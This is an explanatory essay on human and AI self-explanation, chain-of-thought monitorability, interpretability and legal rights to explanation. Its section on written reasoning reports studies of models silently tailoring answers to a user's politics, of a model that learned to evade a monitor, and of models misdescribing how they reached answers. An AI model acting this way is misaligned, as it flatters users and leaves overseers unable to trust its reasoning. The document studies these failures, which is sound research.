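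In another experiment, researchers gave people painful electric shocks during a learning task, then asked them to go through it again. They told some people that the research was very important, and others only that the experimenter was curious. Those given the weaker reason learned faster the second time and their skin reacted less to the shocks, as though they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they didn't report significantly less pain than the others. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed all the comparable studies they could find, and in most of them people's behaviour or bodily reactions changed without any significant change in what they reported.

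People can also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had students write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen freely moved towards the view they had defended. But when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their own behaviour mostly by judging which causes are plausible. For example, a shopper who believes that people choose stockings for their quality says that she did too. On this view, people are often right about themselves because plausible causes are often the real ones. An observer with the same beliefs would be right just as often. People go wrong when the real cause is hard to notice or seems irrelevant, such as the stockings' position in a row.

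In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues demonstrated a more striking failure, which they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch immediately in only about 13 percent of these trials. The figure rose to only about a quarter when it included everyone who later said they had suspected something. Some people explained their choice by citing a feature that only the rejected face had, such as earrings, which can't have been why they chose the other face.

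These people were choosing between strangers' faces, with nothing at stake. Those who missed the swap were also explaining a choice they hadn't made, so the experiment shows how easily people can make up reasons, but not how often they do so for their real choices. The stocking experiment has drawn more criticism. Early critics said Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also objected to the statistical tests in several of the related studies, and when they reanalysed one, they found clear evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking.

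*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the experiment tests knowledge of the wrong thing. Introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, and the position of the stockings was a cause of that process, not part of it. A shopper may know that she compared the knit of each pair and found the last one finest, without knowing why it seemed finest. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it is less helpful to someone deciding whether to rely on her judgement, because the unnoticed cause made that judgement worthless.

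The timing of an explanation also affects its accuracy. Psychologists have compared people who think aloud during a task with people who describe their thinking afterwards. The later descriptions contained substantial forgetting or invention in every task. What an expert says while working is therefore usually better evidence than what the same expert recalls later, though it can still leave out causes the expert was never conscious of.

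### Reasoning that models write down

Many AI models now write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the chief scientist of OpenAI, recalls that the company first became confident in mid-2023 that it could scale up the training of such models. Developers, or AI systems working for them, read the chain of thought to catch a model that is about to do something harmful. Because the model writes it before answering, the chain of thought looks more like thinking aloud than like a recollection.

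In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's chain of thought reveals when the model adjusts its answer to suit the user. They asked 15 models from eight families questions with two opposing sides, such as how a county board should vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and gave them evidence of which side the user would prefer. The evidence was either a plain summary of the user's views or raw material, such as emails or browsing history, from which the model had to infer them. It appeared either in the user's message or in a tool result, as if the model had looked it up.

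An AI judge read each answer without the reasoning and decided whether it took the user's side. It also read the reasoning without the answer and decided whether the model had stated an intention to tailor its answer. If f is the share of answers that took the user's side and s is the share of those whose reasoning stated the intention, then

share that followed the preference silently = f × (1 − s)

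For example, if half the answers take the user's side and 60 percent of those come with a stated intention to do so, 20 percent of all answers follow the user's preference with no such statement.

All 15 models stated the intention in their reasoning more often when the preference came in the user's message than when it came from a tool, by 8 to 77 percentage points. They also stated it openly more often when given plain summaries than when given raw material. Failure to understand the emails and browsing histories doesn't alone explain this, because 11 of the models read this kind of evidence in a separate task, and each identified the user's side more than 80 percent of the time.

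Gema and colleagues counted an answer only if the same model had taken no firm position on that question when it had no evidence of the user's views. But with two sides to choose from, some answers probably matched the user's preference by coincidence, and omitting the preference from the reasoning was accurate in those cases. If models also give less weight to what tools return, a larger share of the matches there would be coincidences, which could explain part of the gap. A second AI judge confirmed the main comparisons but found more stated intentions in every model, so the overall level of openness is also uncertain.

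Asking the models to be more open had mixed results. One instruction told them to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it had shaped the answer. In seven models, this narrowed the gap between how often they followed preferences from tools without saying so and how often they did the same with preferences in users' messages. In four others, it widened the gap. In four of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models silently followed preferences in users' messages more often. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning changed the gap by no more than 7 percentage points in any model.

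Earlier tests controlled better for coincidence. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. In cases where the hint made the model switch to the suggested answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, also describes a 2023 experiment that closely resembles the one with the stockings. The correct answer came first in every example in the prompt, and the models began to favour the first option on new questions.

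Models can also misdescribe how they reached a correct answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the total while another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described adding the 6 and the 9 and carrying the 1, as children learn to do at school. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's theory well, because the model was trained on many human explanations of addition and gave the usual one.

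A chain of thought can be incomplete and still be useful. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors catch more misbehaviour when they read it than when they see only a model's actions, and that longer chains are usually more informative. Gema and colleagues found a much smaller benefit. Their main monitor, another AI model, had to identify answers that followed the user's preference. Given one such answer and one other, it would have rated the right one higher 71 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Reading the reasoning added only 1 or 2 points when the preference was in the user's message and made no detectable difference when it came from a tool. The tasks may explain the difference between the two studies, because a model planning complicated sabotage may need to write down the steps, but it can lean towards a user's politics without writing out any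 reasoning.

A model's chain of thought is becoming a less dependable source of evidence about why it acts as it does. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) studied two signs that a model may be hard to monitor: how well it can solve problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what that reasoning shows. Models that are better at predicting text tend to do better without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its reasoning. OpenAI calls these signs imperfect but expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor.

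The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a similar conclusion from testing models before their release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some have weakened faster than they expected.

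Developers may be able to slow or reverse this. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its own answer. Their measure is mutual information, which is how much reading the reasoning, R, reduces a reader's uncertainty, H, about the answer, A:

I(R; A) = H(A) − H(A given R)

The measure is zero if the reader already knows the answer or if the reasoning is unrelated to it. Bakker and Anwar tried this training on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, in one case because the model had learned to evade a monitor. It improved monitoring in all three. In models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor, the training made unsafe answers easier to predict from the reasoning.

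Reasoning that predicts a model's answer is useful to anyone who wants warning of what the model is about to do, but it may not faithfully explain the answer. Someone could predict an answer perfectly from a skilful excuse. If a shopper thought aloud about the superb knit of the last pair of stockings, a listener would know she was going to choose that pair, but wouldn't know she was choosing it because of its position.

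### What models can report about themselves

A model's internal numbers may contain information about its workings that the text it writes leaves out. Researchers test this by adding something to those numbers while keeping the input text the same, so the model can't detect the change from the text.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic developed a method called concept injection, which he describes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He first records how a model's internal values change when a concept, such as text in capital letters, is present. He then adds that pattern to the model during an unrelated conversation and asks whether it notices anything unusual. In some trials the model identified the concept. When he added the pattern for capital letters, it reported something "overly intense" and high in volume.

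A model may also detect an injection and give no sign of it. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept while a model processed earlier text, removed it, and then asked the model whether an injection had taken place. The probability of "yes" was 0.3 percent after an injection and 0.2 percent without one, as if the model had detected nothing. When the question also explained how a model might have access to its earlier internal states, the probability rose to 39.9 percent after an injection, but by only 0.6 percentage points without one. Asking a model once, with one wording, is therefore a poor way to find out what it can report.

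Critics' main doubts about such experiments are that an injection may simply make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to anything, and that a model may notice something abnormal without any real insight into its own state. To address the first doubt, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) designed a harder test in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They gave a model ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked for the label of the affected word or "none". Guessing among the ten words would be right about 10 percent of the time. Three small models, from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, averaged 66, 54 and 44 percent.

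The researchers had selected concepts that the models were good at locating, so these scores overstate the models' general ability. The models also reported changes that had not happened. When there was no injection, the Llama model was right only 63 percent of the time, and with one set of shuffled labels it wrongly reported an injection in 87 percent of trials. Zou and colleagues accept that the models may be detecting anomalies, but argue that detecting an anomaly in one's own internal state can count as introspection.

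Being able to detect tampering reliably would not enable a model to explain why it gave a particular answer. Lindsey himself points out that concept injection puts models in a situation they never face in training or ordinary use, and that it is unclear what the results mean for more natural conditions.

Other experiments test whether models can describe their own habits. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky. Afterwards the model described itself as inclined to take risks. This ability is useful because a developer could ask a model about tendencies that nobody meant to teach it. But the model could give this description without examining itself, since training may have pushed it to act like a bold character in general, which would include both taking risks and calling itself bold.

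One test of inside knowledge is whether a model knows itself better than an outsider does. Felix Binder and colleagues found in 2025 that models could predict their own behaviour better than another model trained on the same evidence about it. But when models judged whether sentences were grammatical, their judgements matched the probabilities in their own networks no better than those in other models' networks. *Agentic Large Language Models* calls the overall evidence for privileged self-knowledge mixed, and the evidence about people could reasonably be called mixed too. Hadza bow-makers, for instance, understood some trade-offs in their bows but not others.

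### Looking inside the network

Outside investigators don't have to rely on what a model says, because they can change its network and see what happens. Zou and colleagues did this to find out how their models produced the reports. A language model contains many attention heads, small components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers ran the same prompt with and without an injection and copied the output of selected heads from one run into the other. If this changed the answer, those heads had affected it.

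Researchers found a group of 32 attention heads, between 3 and 4 percent of the total, that influenced whether a model reported any change at all. One or two heads in a later layer influenced which word it named. When they made these later heads attend to a different word, the model usually named that word instead. This kind of explanation is much better than a model's own account because researchers can test it by intervening.

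It also covers only one artificial task, in models with 4 to 12 billion weights, while the largest models that Gema and colleagues tested have over a trillion. Even on this task it is incomplete, since copying over the later heads did not fully restore the reports, and redirecting them had a weaker effect in the Gemma model. Other methods cover more of a network by replacing parts of it with a separately trained approximation that is easier to read. Zou and colleagues warn that the features found in such an approximation may not match what the original network does.

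In 2026, researchers can often use interpretability to show that a network represents a certain concept, and sometimes to show which components produce a certain behaviour. They can't yet fully explain why a leading model made a complicated decision. AISI thinks no other method can fully replace models' written reasoning for oversight, even though that reasoning is becoming less reliable.

The work on AlphaZero shows how far a partial method can go when its target is a skill worth learning. Schut and colleagues began with the program's own search. In a given chess position, AlphaZero considers many lines of play and picks one. The researchers assumed that it preferred that line because of some concept, and looked for a direction v in the network's internal values, z, that was more strongly present along the chosen line than along inferior ones:

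v · z(chosen) ≥ v · z(inferior), at every step of the line

Many directions can satisfy this, so the researchers chose the one whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, which leaves most entries at zero and makes the direction as simple as possible. To check that such directions affect how the network plays, they tried the method on concepts that chess players already have names for. Strengthening one of these directions inside the network made AlphaZero better at puzzles about that concept, so the network was using the information, not merely storing it.

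Fewer than 2 in 100 of the new directions passed both filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, the researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions and checked whether it then chose AlphaZero's moves in new ones. The weaker version learned much more from these examples than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6 percent of the candidates, and the test for novelty removed 27.1 percent of the rest. Many of the discarded directions represented familiar ideas or applied only to a single position, so they don't necessarily contain deep, hidden knowledge.

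In the human study, each of the four grandmasters first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations, but no explanation in words. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles per round | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
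| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but the fourth by only one puzzle. No comparison group studied ordinary puzzles in the second round, so practice or easier positions in the last round could explain some of the improvement. "Correct" means only that the player chose AlphaZero's move. Sometimes a grandmaster mentioned that move in his comments and then played a different one.

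The comments are better evidence of understanding than the scores. In one position, a grandmaster wanted to develop his bishop to a natural square immediately. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, to attack a knight. This invited Black to chase the bishop away with a pawn, and AlphaZero then moved it back to the natural square. After seeing the calculations, the grandmaster explained that the pawn's advance spoiled Black's plan on that side of the board and gave White a target to attack. He solved none of the four puzzles about this concept in the first round and two of four in the last. With another concept, which involved gaining space instead of winning back lost material, a player found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed its move in a new position in the last.

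The grandmaster gives a good rationale for the move, but it may not describe how AlphaZero found it. The rationale is enough for someone who wants to play better chess, but someone who wants to predict how AlphaZero will behave in an unusual position needs to know what the network responds to. A player's commentary can be as mistaken about that as Claude's explanation was about how it does addition.

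For years, players knew only that AlphaZero's moves won games, but people can now state and use the reasons for some of them. The same happened with the nurses who could sense an infection before they could name its signs. In both cases, experts did part of the work of finding the reasons. Ideas are also unusually easy to check in chess, because a strong program can test one within minutes by playing it out. A hospital that extracted an unfamiliar concept from a diagnostic model would have to wait to see what happened to its patients to check it.

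## When is asking AI for an explanation a double standard?

Nurses who could sense an infection in a newborn were useful before anyone could name the signs they were responding to. A diagnostic model with an equally good record might not be accepted as readily. In 2018 a committee of the British House of Lords wrote that an AI system with a substantial impact on someone's life should not be used "unless it can generate a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. The committee also wanted regulators to be able to require more transparent systems in law, medicine and finance, even if these were less accurate.

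In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that asking AI for an explanation is a double standard, because judges, doctors and loan officers can't fully explain their decisions either. But asking more of a machine than of a person is a double standard only if no relevant difference between them justifies it, and critics of the paper think there are several such differences.

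### The argument from human opacity

Zerilli and colleagues argue that people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. They quote a researcher who says that a human credit checker is more likely to give a loan to a well-dressed young applicant than to an unshaven one. Few credit checkers would record appearance as their reason. The experiments on stockings and swapped photographs also support this argument.

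Zerilli and colleagues object to explanations that go into a system's internal workings, because nobody expects such explanations from people. If Mary stays in on a Saturday night, she can say that she spent too much last week and is saving for a home, and no one asks about her neurons. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls explaining behaviour through beliefs and desires "the intentional stance". Zerilli and colleagues don't oppose a legal right to an explanation, but they want explanations of AI decisions at a similar level. For example, a bank could tell an applicant which facts about her counted most, or which change would have got her the loan.

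Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates their case as an argument with two premises:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If so, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. It is therefore a mistake to demand this.

In *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, Peters (2022) rejects the first premise. He grants that people often invent reasons after the fact, but argues that they then try to live up to them. A manager who says she turned down a candidate for lack of experience invites criticism if she hires someone with less the next day. In a follow-up to the experiment with swapped photographs, people who had defended a face they hadn't chosen later chose it when they saw the pair again. In another study, researchers tricked people into defending a political view opposite to their own. Many still held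 the new view a week later, especially if they had given reasons for it.

Peters contrasts this with AI systems in which one program makes the decision and a second, simpler one generates a plausible reason for it. The second program has no influence on the first. Suppose a model predicts who will reoffend partly from ethnicity, and ethnicity correlates with age in its data. The second program may give age as the deciding factor, and it will keep doing so while the model continues to use ethnicity.

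Consistently acting on a stated reason makes a person more predictable, but it doesn't make the reason a good one. An officer who has passed off a prejudice as concern about job security may start refusing everyone with an insecure job. Peters also infers that people mostly keep to their stated reasons, since others seldom accuse them of inconsistency, but a refused applicant rarely learns how the same officer treated anyone else. His contrast between people and AI fits newer models less well, because what a model writes in its chain of thought can influence its answer. When Peters wrote, he knew of no study comparing how well human and AI explanations predict later decisions.

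Hill disputes the second premise instead. People's hidden mental processes evolved slowly and are much alike from one person to the next. Any unconscious motives a judge has won't lead her to turn the universe into paper clips, a standard example of how an AI system might carry out an instruction disastrously. AI systems learn from very different data with different goals, and they change fast. Hill also argues that people's racism takes predictable forms, while a model could develop new forms of racism, hidden in new ways. On this view, hidden processes should be judged by how stable, uniform and safe they are.

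This is a good reason to examine AI systems more closely than people, but not yet a reason to ask them for explanations. Hill points out that a plausible explanation can hide the process that would alarm people, so someone who fears what a system might do needs a faithful explanation or thorough tests. The argument also depends on AI remaining unfamiliar. Hill allows that the difference might disappear if there were only one kind of opaque AI, it changed as slowly as people do, and people had watched it for a long time.

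### Design faults and proper black boxes

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, describe two situations that they think justify a higher standard of explanation for AI than for people. One is when a system has a design fault. In October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 Max, crashed and killed 189 people after a faulty sensor sent the flight-control software an incorrect angle reading. In Dennett's terms, the software "believed" that the plane's nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. That account leaves out the design's heavy reliance on a single sensor, which is what engineers most needed to know.

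Investigators also look beneath people's reasons. Some people with a neurological disorder shout obscenities involuntarily, and those who know this don't explain the swearing by what the person wanted to say. Günther and Kasirzadeh agree that the same principle applies to people and machines, but it is more feasible to apply to machines because engineers can inspect software far better than doctors can inspect a brain. Engineers can also redesign the software, which Günther and Kasirzadeh think makes people more responsible for what it does. So looking for the fault at whatever level it lies can lead to heavier demands on machines without being a double standard.

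The other situation involves what they call proper black boxes, systems whose behaviour no account in terms of reasons can reliably predict. They imagine an image-recognition network that detects dogs with the help of a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1/x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

where each x stands for the colour of one pixel. Nobody can translate this into a belief such as "dogs have four legs". Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that people have no choice but to rely on explanations of the design. Their example does show that an explanation in ordinary terms may be unavailable. It doesn't show that the other kind would help anyone, because a doctor or a loan applicant could do nothing with a list of pixel formulas. If neither kind is useful, the choice is between testing the network thoroughly and not using it.

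*AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues for transparency on the grounds that opaque decisions threaten people's autonomy. That threat is the same whether a committee or a model makes the decision, so the demand for transparency applies to both. The paper also notes that people reveal little about how they decide. For example, a hiring committee may say that a candidate's references were unconvincing, but it never specifies what went on in its members' brains.

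### Why human decisions seem easier to understand

Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues asked people online to imagine that either an expert or an algorithm was deciding whether a defendant would reoffend, whether a scan showed a disease or whom to hire after a video interview. Young (2022), in *Decisions made by human experts can be as inscrutable as those made by algorithms*, reports that in all three cases people said they understood the expert's way of deciding better than the algorithm's. Other participants first had to explain how the expert or the algorithm would decide, a task that tends to make people more realistic about what they know. They rated their understanding of both lower, but the effect was larger for the expert, and in some cases the difference between the two disappeared.

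The researchers think people project their own way of thinking onto experts. When participants were told that non-experts could easily judge a defendant's risk, they claimed to understand the expert better, but not the algorithm. When they had to reflect on how they differed from a radiologist, they claimed to understand the radiologist less. Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence*, found the same illusion about doctors in experiments with 2,699 people, and concluded that it helps explain why patients resist medical AI.

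Even if an illusion explains why people demand explanations from AI, the demand can still be reasonable. A citizen may overrate how well she understands judges and still be right to want reasons from a risk-scoring program that handles thousands of cases. Young also points out that a judge has completed years of competitive training, which is some evidence of good judgement even if she never explains herself. Bonezzi and colleagues worry that people will hold back opaque algorithms that are more accurate than humans. Young replies that clear evidence of this accuracy would do more to persuade a sceptical public.

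The illusion can also favour AI. *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency* (Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak) found that people felt they understood an algorithm merely because they believed an explanation was available, even if they never read it. This feeling could lead them to rely on the algorithm without good reason. A company might therefore gain its customers' trust by linking to an explanation that nobody reads.

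### What an explanation is for

People want explanations for different purposes, and an explanation that is good for one can be useless or harmful for another.

| Purpose | Does an explanation serve it? | What an unfaithful one can do | Would testing serve it better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Sometimes, if it gives the checker information she lacks | Make a wrong answer convincing | Yes for error rates, less so for a single case |
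| Contesting a decision | Yes, because the person needs something to dispute | Send her after the wrong fact | Not for her own facts, but yes for showing unequal treatment |
| Assigning responsibility | Partly, if it covers the choices people made | Shift blame to the wrong party | Only in part: tests can find a fault, and records show whose it was |
| Predicting behaviour in new conditions | Yes, if it is faithful | Create confidence where the track record runs out | Only for conditions that testers can reproduce |
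| Detecting bad aims | Only if it is faithful | Hide the aim | Partly, since a system may behave well only during tests |

Many researchers favour counterfactual explanations for contesting decisions. These describe what would have had to be different for a person to get another result. An immigration service might tell an applicant that she would have received a residence permit with more money in the bank. Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, accepts that this gives people a way forward but thinks it also gives the state power over them. The applicant doesn't learn why the money matters, so she has to take the advice on authority. In a child protection case, a program could tell parents to move house or get mental health treatment if they want their child back. Many different changes would usually reverse a decision, and the system's designers choose which ones people hear about.

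Pamuk says governments should justify the whole system in terms the public can judge, including how it distributes benefits and burdens. That would help voters and campaigners more than the applicant, who still needs to know whether the service misread her bank statement.

Some philosophers would ask for each decision to be justified with reasons why it is right, whether or not the system used those reasons to reach it. In one of their examples, an AI system recommends palliative care to a man with advanced cancer, partly because of his ethnicity. Learning this might lead him to reject good advice. It would help him more to learn that chemotherapy would probably spoil his enjoyment of food, because he sees little point in living longer without that enjoyment.

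Justification is a useful alternative to explanation when a patient and a doctor can check the argument, but it is much weaker protection against discrimination. A lender's model could hold black applicants to a higher standard than white ones while a second program supplied a respectable reason for each refusal. The philosophers who propose justification reply that lenders would have to compare many decisions to find such unfairness even with a transparent model. They are right, but a justification doesn't show what the model responds to, so it is a poor guide to what the model will do next.

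Assigning responsibility requires a different kind of information. Several public bodies and companies may have contributed to a system, and *If transparency is the solution, are we really addressing the problems* (Smith, 2025) points out that an explanation of why someone lost a benefit may reveal nothing about biased data or a private supplier's influence. The supplier can also cite trade secrets to withhold information.

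Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that companies sometimes use such claims to hide choices that serve themselves at the public's expense. They propose looking first at a system's error rates, the kinds of error it makes and how these differ between social groups. Companies can publish these figures without revealing secrets or helping applicants to cheat. A large disparity would then oblige a company to explain itself and disclose more.

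Only a faithful explanation helps to predict what a system will do in new conditions. In Peters's example, "age" predicts the model's decisions quite well as long as age and ethnicity are correlated. If a court started using the model in a city where they aren't, the explanation would stop predicting the model's decisions, and the court would have no warning.

### Do explanations help people catch AI errors?

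People are bad at catching an AI system's mistakes once they trust it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

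In recent experiments, explanations have mostly failed to alert people to bad suggestions from AI. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people overrode wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without an explanation and 37.7 percent with one, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations did improve people's decisions slightly overall, because people followed good advice more often. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), when the AI system was wrong, people were right 33.67 percent of the time whether they saw only its prediction or its explanation as well.

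A transparent model's mistakes can also be hard to spot. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) found that people who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its outputs but worse at spotting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

Explanations can also do harm. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* summarises an experiment, published in August 2026, in which nearly 800 people judged skin conditions with an AI system. When the system was right, its fluent explanations raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13 percent, and when it was wrong, they lowered it by about 21 percent. If these are percentage points, and x is the share of cases the system gets right, laypeople gain on average only when

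13x > 21(1 − x)

which means that the system has to be right more than 62 percent of the time. An accurate system can therefore improve laypeople's average results while making them worse at noticing its errors.

Primary care doctors in the same experiment held steady even when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. The lead author, Orson Xu, thinks experts can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas beginners may treat it as part of the evidence. But doctors also deferred more to the AI system if they saw its answer before forming their own.

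Some results are more encouraging. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024) reports that 76 dermatologists diagnosed more accurately with predictions and explanations than with predictions alone. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* examines laypeople reading radiology reports. In tasks where both they and the AI system were wrong at first, they shifted to the right answer after seeing explanations for the wrong predictions, apparently because the explanations made them reconsider.

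A reanalysis of two earlier studies may explain why the results differ. According to *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025), explanations helped people detect deceptive texts but hardly helped them judge whether a text was positive or negative. In the second task, the explanations contained little that people hadn't already taken into account. An explanation is more likely to help if it points out something that the checker has missed and can verify.

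Developers can try to train for this. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to write explanations using data on how people respond to them. Participants judged whether a person or an AI system had written a text. They were right 50.2 percent of the time with the text alone, which is no better than guessing, and 63.8 percent with the model's explanations. With ordinary explanations, an AI model standing in for a participant scored 76.4 percent, while people remained close to chance. A developer who tests explanations only on other AI models could therefore badly overestimate how much they help people.

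Making explanations more persuasive doesn't seem to help. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 percent of people who saw only the AI system's predictions were more accurate than the system. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with persuasive ones.

Medical researchers have seldom studied whether explanations help doctors catch errors. Of the 51 studies reviewed in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, only six tested safety directly, for example by including cases that the AI system had got wrong. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the studies that found harm, clinicians accepted 86 percent of the deliberate errors. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to slow people down or set out opposing arguments.

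Overseers may do better to form their own judgement separately from the AI system's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared AI advice with explanations against a method that combines independent judgements from people and an AI system. The combination was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse at detecting fake hotel reviews, because people alone were right only 51.1 percent of the time and so had little to contribute. Requiring explanations may therefore not help staff find errors, and an organisation can test this by inserting known errors and counting how many its staff catch with and without explanations.

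### What the law asks

European law sets stricter rules for automated decisions than for human ones, though it doesn't require disclosure of a machine's inner workings. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied across the EU since 2018, restricts decisions made by machines alone. Smith notes that this protection covers only decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. For these decisions, Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2023, the EU Court of Justice widened the protection by ruling that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

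In February 2025, the court explained in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* what people can ask for. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different data about her would have changed the result might be. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it has to show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the interests on each side.

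The words "actually applied" exclude a made-up reason, however plausible. In other respects, the judgment is close to what Zerilli and colleagues wanted, and Pamuk's objections to counterfactuals also apply to it. Smith considers it unclear whether recent case law will close the gap between the rights people have on paper and those they can enforce.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one way, because it also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess credit. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation that made it for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article was due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the act's duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Article 86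 depends on the high-risk category, so people probably can't make full use of it before then.

US credit law treats people and machines more alike. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant the specific main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. The reasons must be factors in her record that the loan officer actually reviewed or, if a scoring system made the decision, factors that the system actually scored. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. The official commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

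Outside such rules, whether people must give reasons depends on their role. Judges usually have to publish reasons, partly because people need to know the basis for a decision to appeal against it. Juries in England and the United States normally give a verdict without reasons. Doctors and recruiters don't have to explain every decision, but Young reports that some US states require companies that hire by algorithm to explain the steps. When people don't have to give reasons, the law often relies on other safeguards, such as a jury's size, a professional licence or a second opinion.

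### One loan, refused twice

Suppose Ana asks a bank for a loan of €10,000. An officer reads her file, talks to her and refuses. When she asks why, he says she hasn't been in her job long enough. At a second bank, a model estimates that she has a 9 percent chance of defaulting. The bank lends only to people below 8 percent, so it refuses too. In its letter, it also cites her short time in her job, and adds that another year there would have lowered the estimate to 7.6 percent.

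Either reason lets Ana ask the bank to correct a mistake, such as a file that says she has worked there for one year when she has worked there for four. But suppose both banks actually refused her because of her neighbourhood. The officer distrusts people who live there, without realising it. The model learned that her postcode predicts default, and the program that writes the letters picked out time in the job because it tends to go with postcode. Ana might wait a year to build up time in her job, only for both banks to refuse her again.

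The second bank can find this out much more easily. It can run her application again, changing only the postcode. If the estimate drops to 6 percent, the letter was misleading. The test can miss a model that infers the neighbourhood from other details, but the bank can vary those too. The first bank can't repeat the officer's first meeting with Ana using a different address. It could compare his refusal rates for two neighbourhoods, but if the true rates were 20 and 25 percent, it would need about 1,100 applicants from each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Those applicants would also differ in more than their address.

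In the United States, both banks would have broken the rule that reasons must reflect what the decision-maker actually considered, though only the second could easily discover this. In the EU, Ana could use the GDPR to demand an explanation from the second bank, but not from the first if its officer used no automated score. The second bank's heavier duty is reasonable here because its model may be used at every branch, so a hidden fault would affect many more people than one officer's prejudice, and because the bank can easily check the model. A regulator would apply a double standard if it banned the model because nobody could trace its millions of weights but accepted the officer's one-sentence explanation without checking it.

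### A test for explanation requirements

Anyone who wants to know whether a requirement is sound can ask four questions:

- What will someone do with the explanation?
- Does the kind of explanation on offer serve that purpose, and does it do so better than testing would?
- Would the same requirement apply to a person in the same role? If not, which difference justifies this: the number of people affected, less familiar ways of failing, easier inspection, or the lack of checks that apply to people?
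- What does the requirement cost, compared with the decision-maker who would otherwise do the job?

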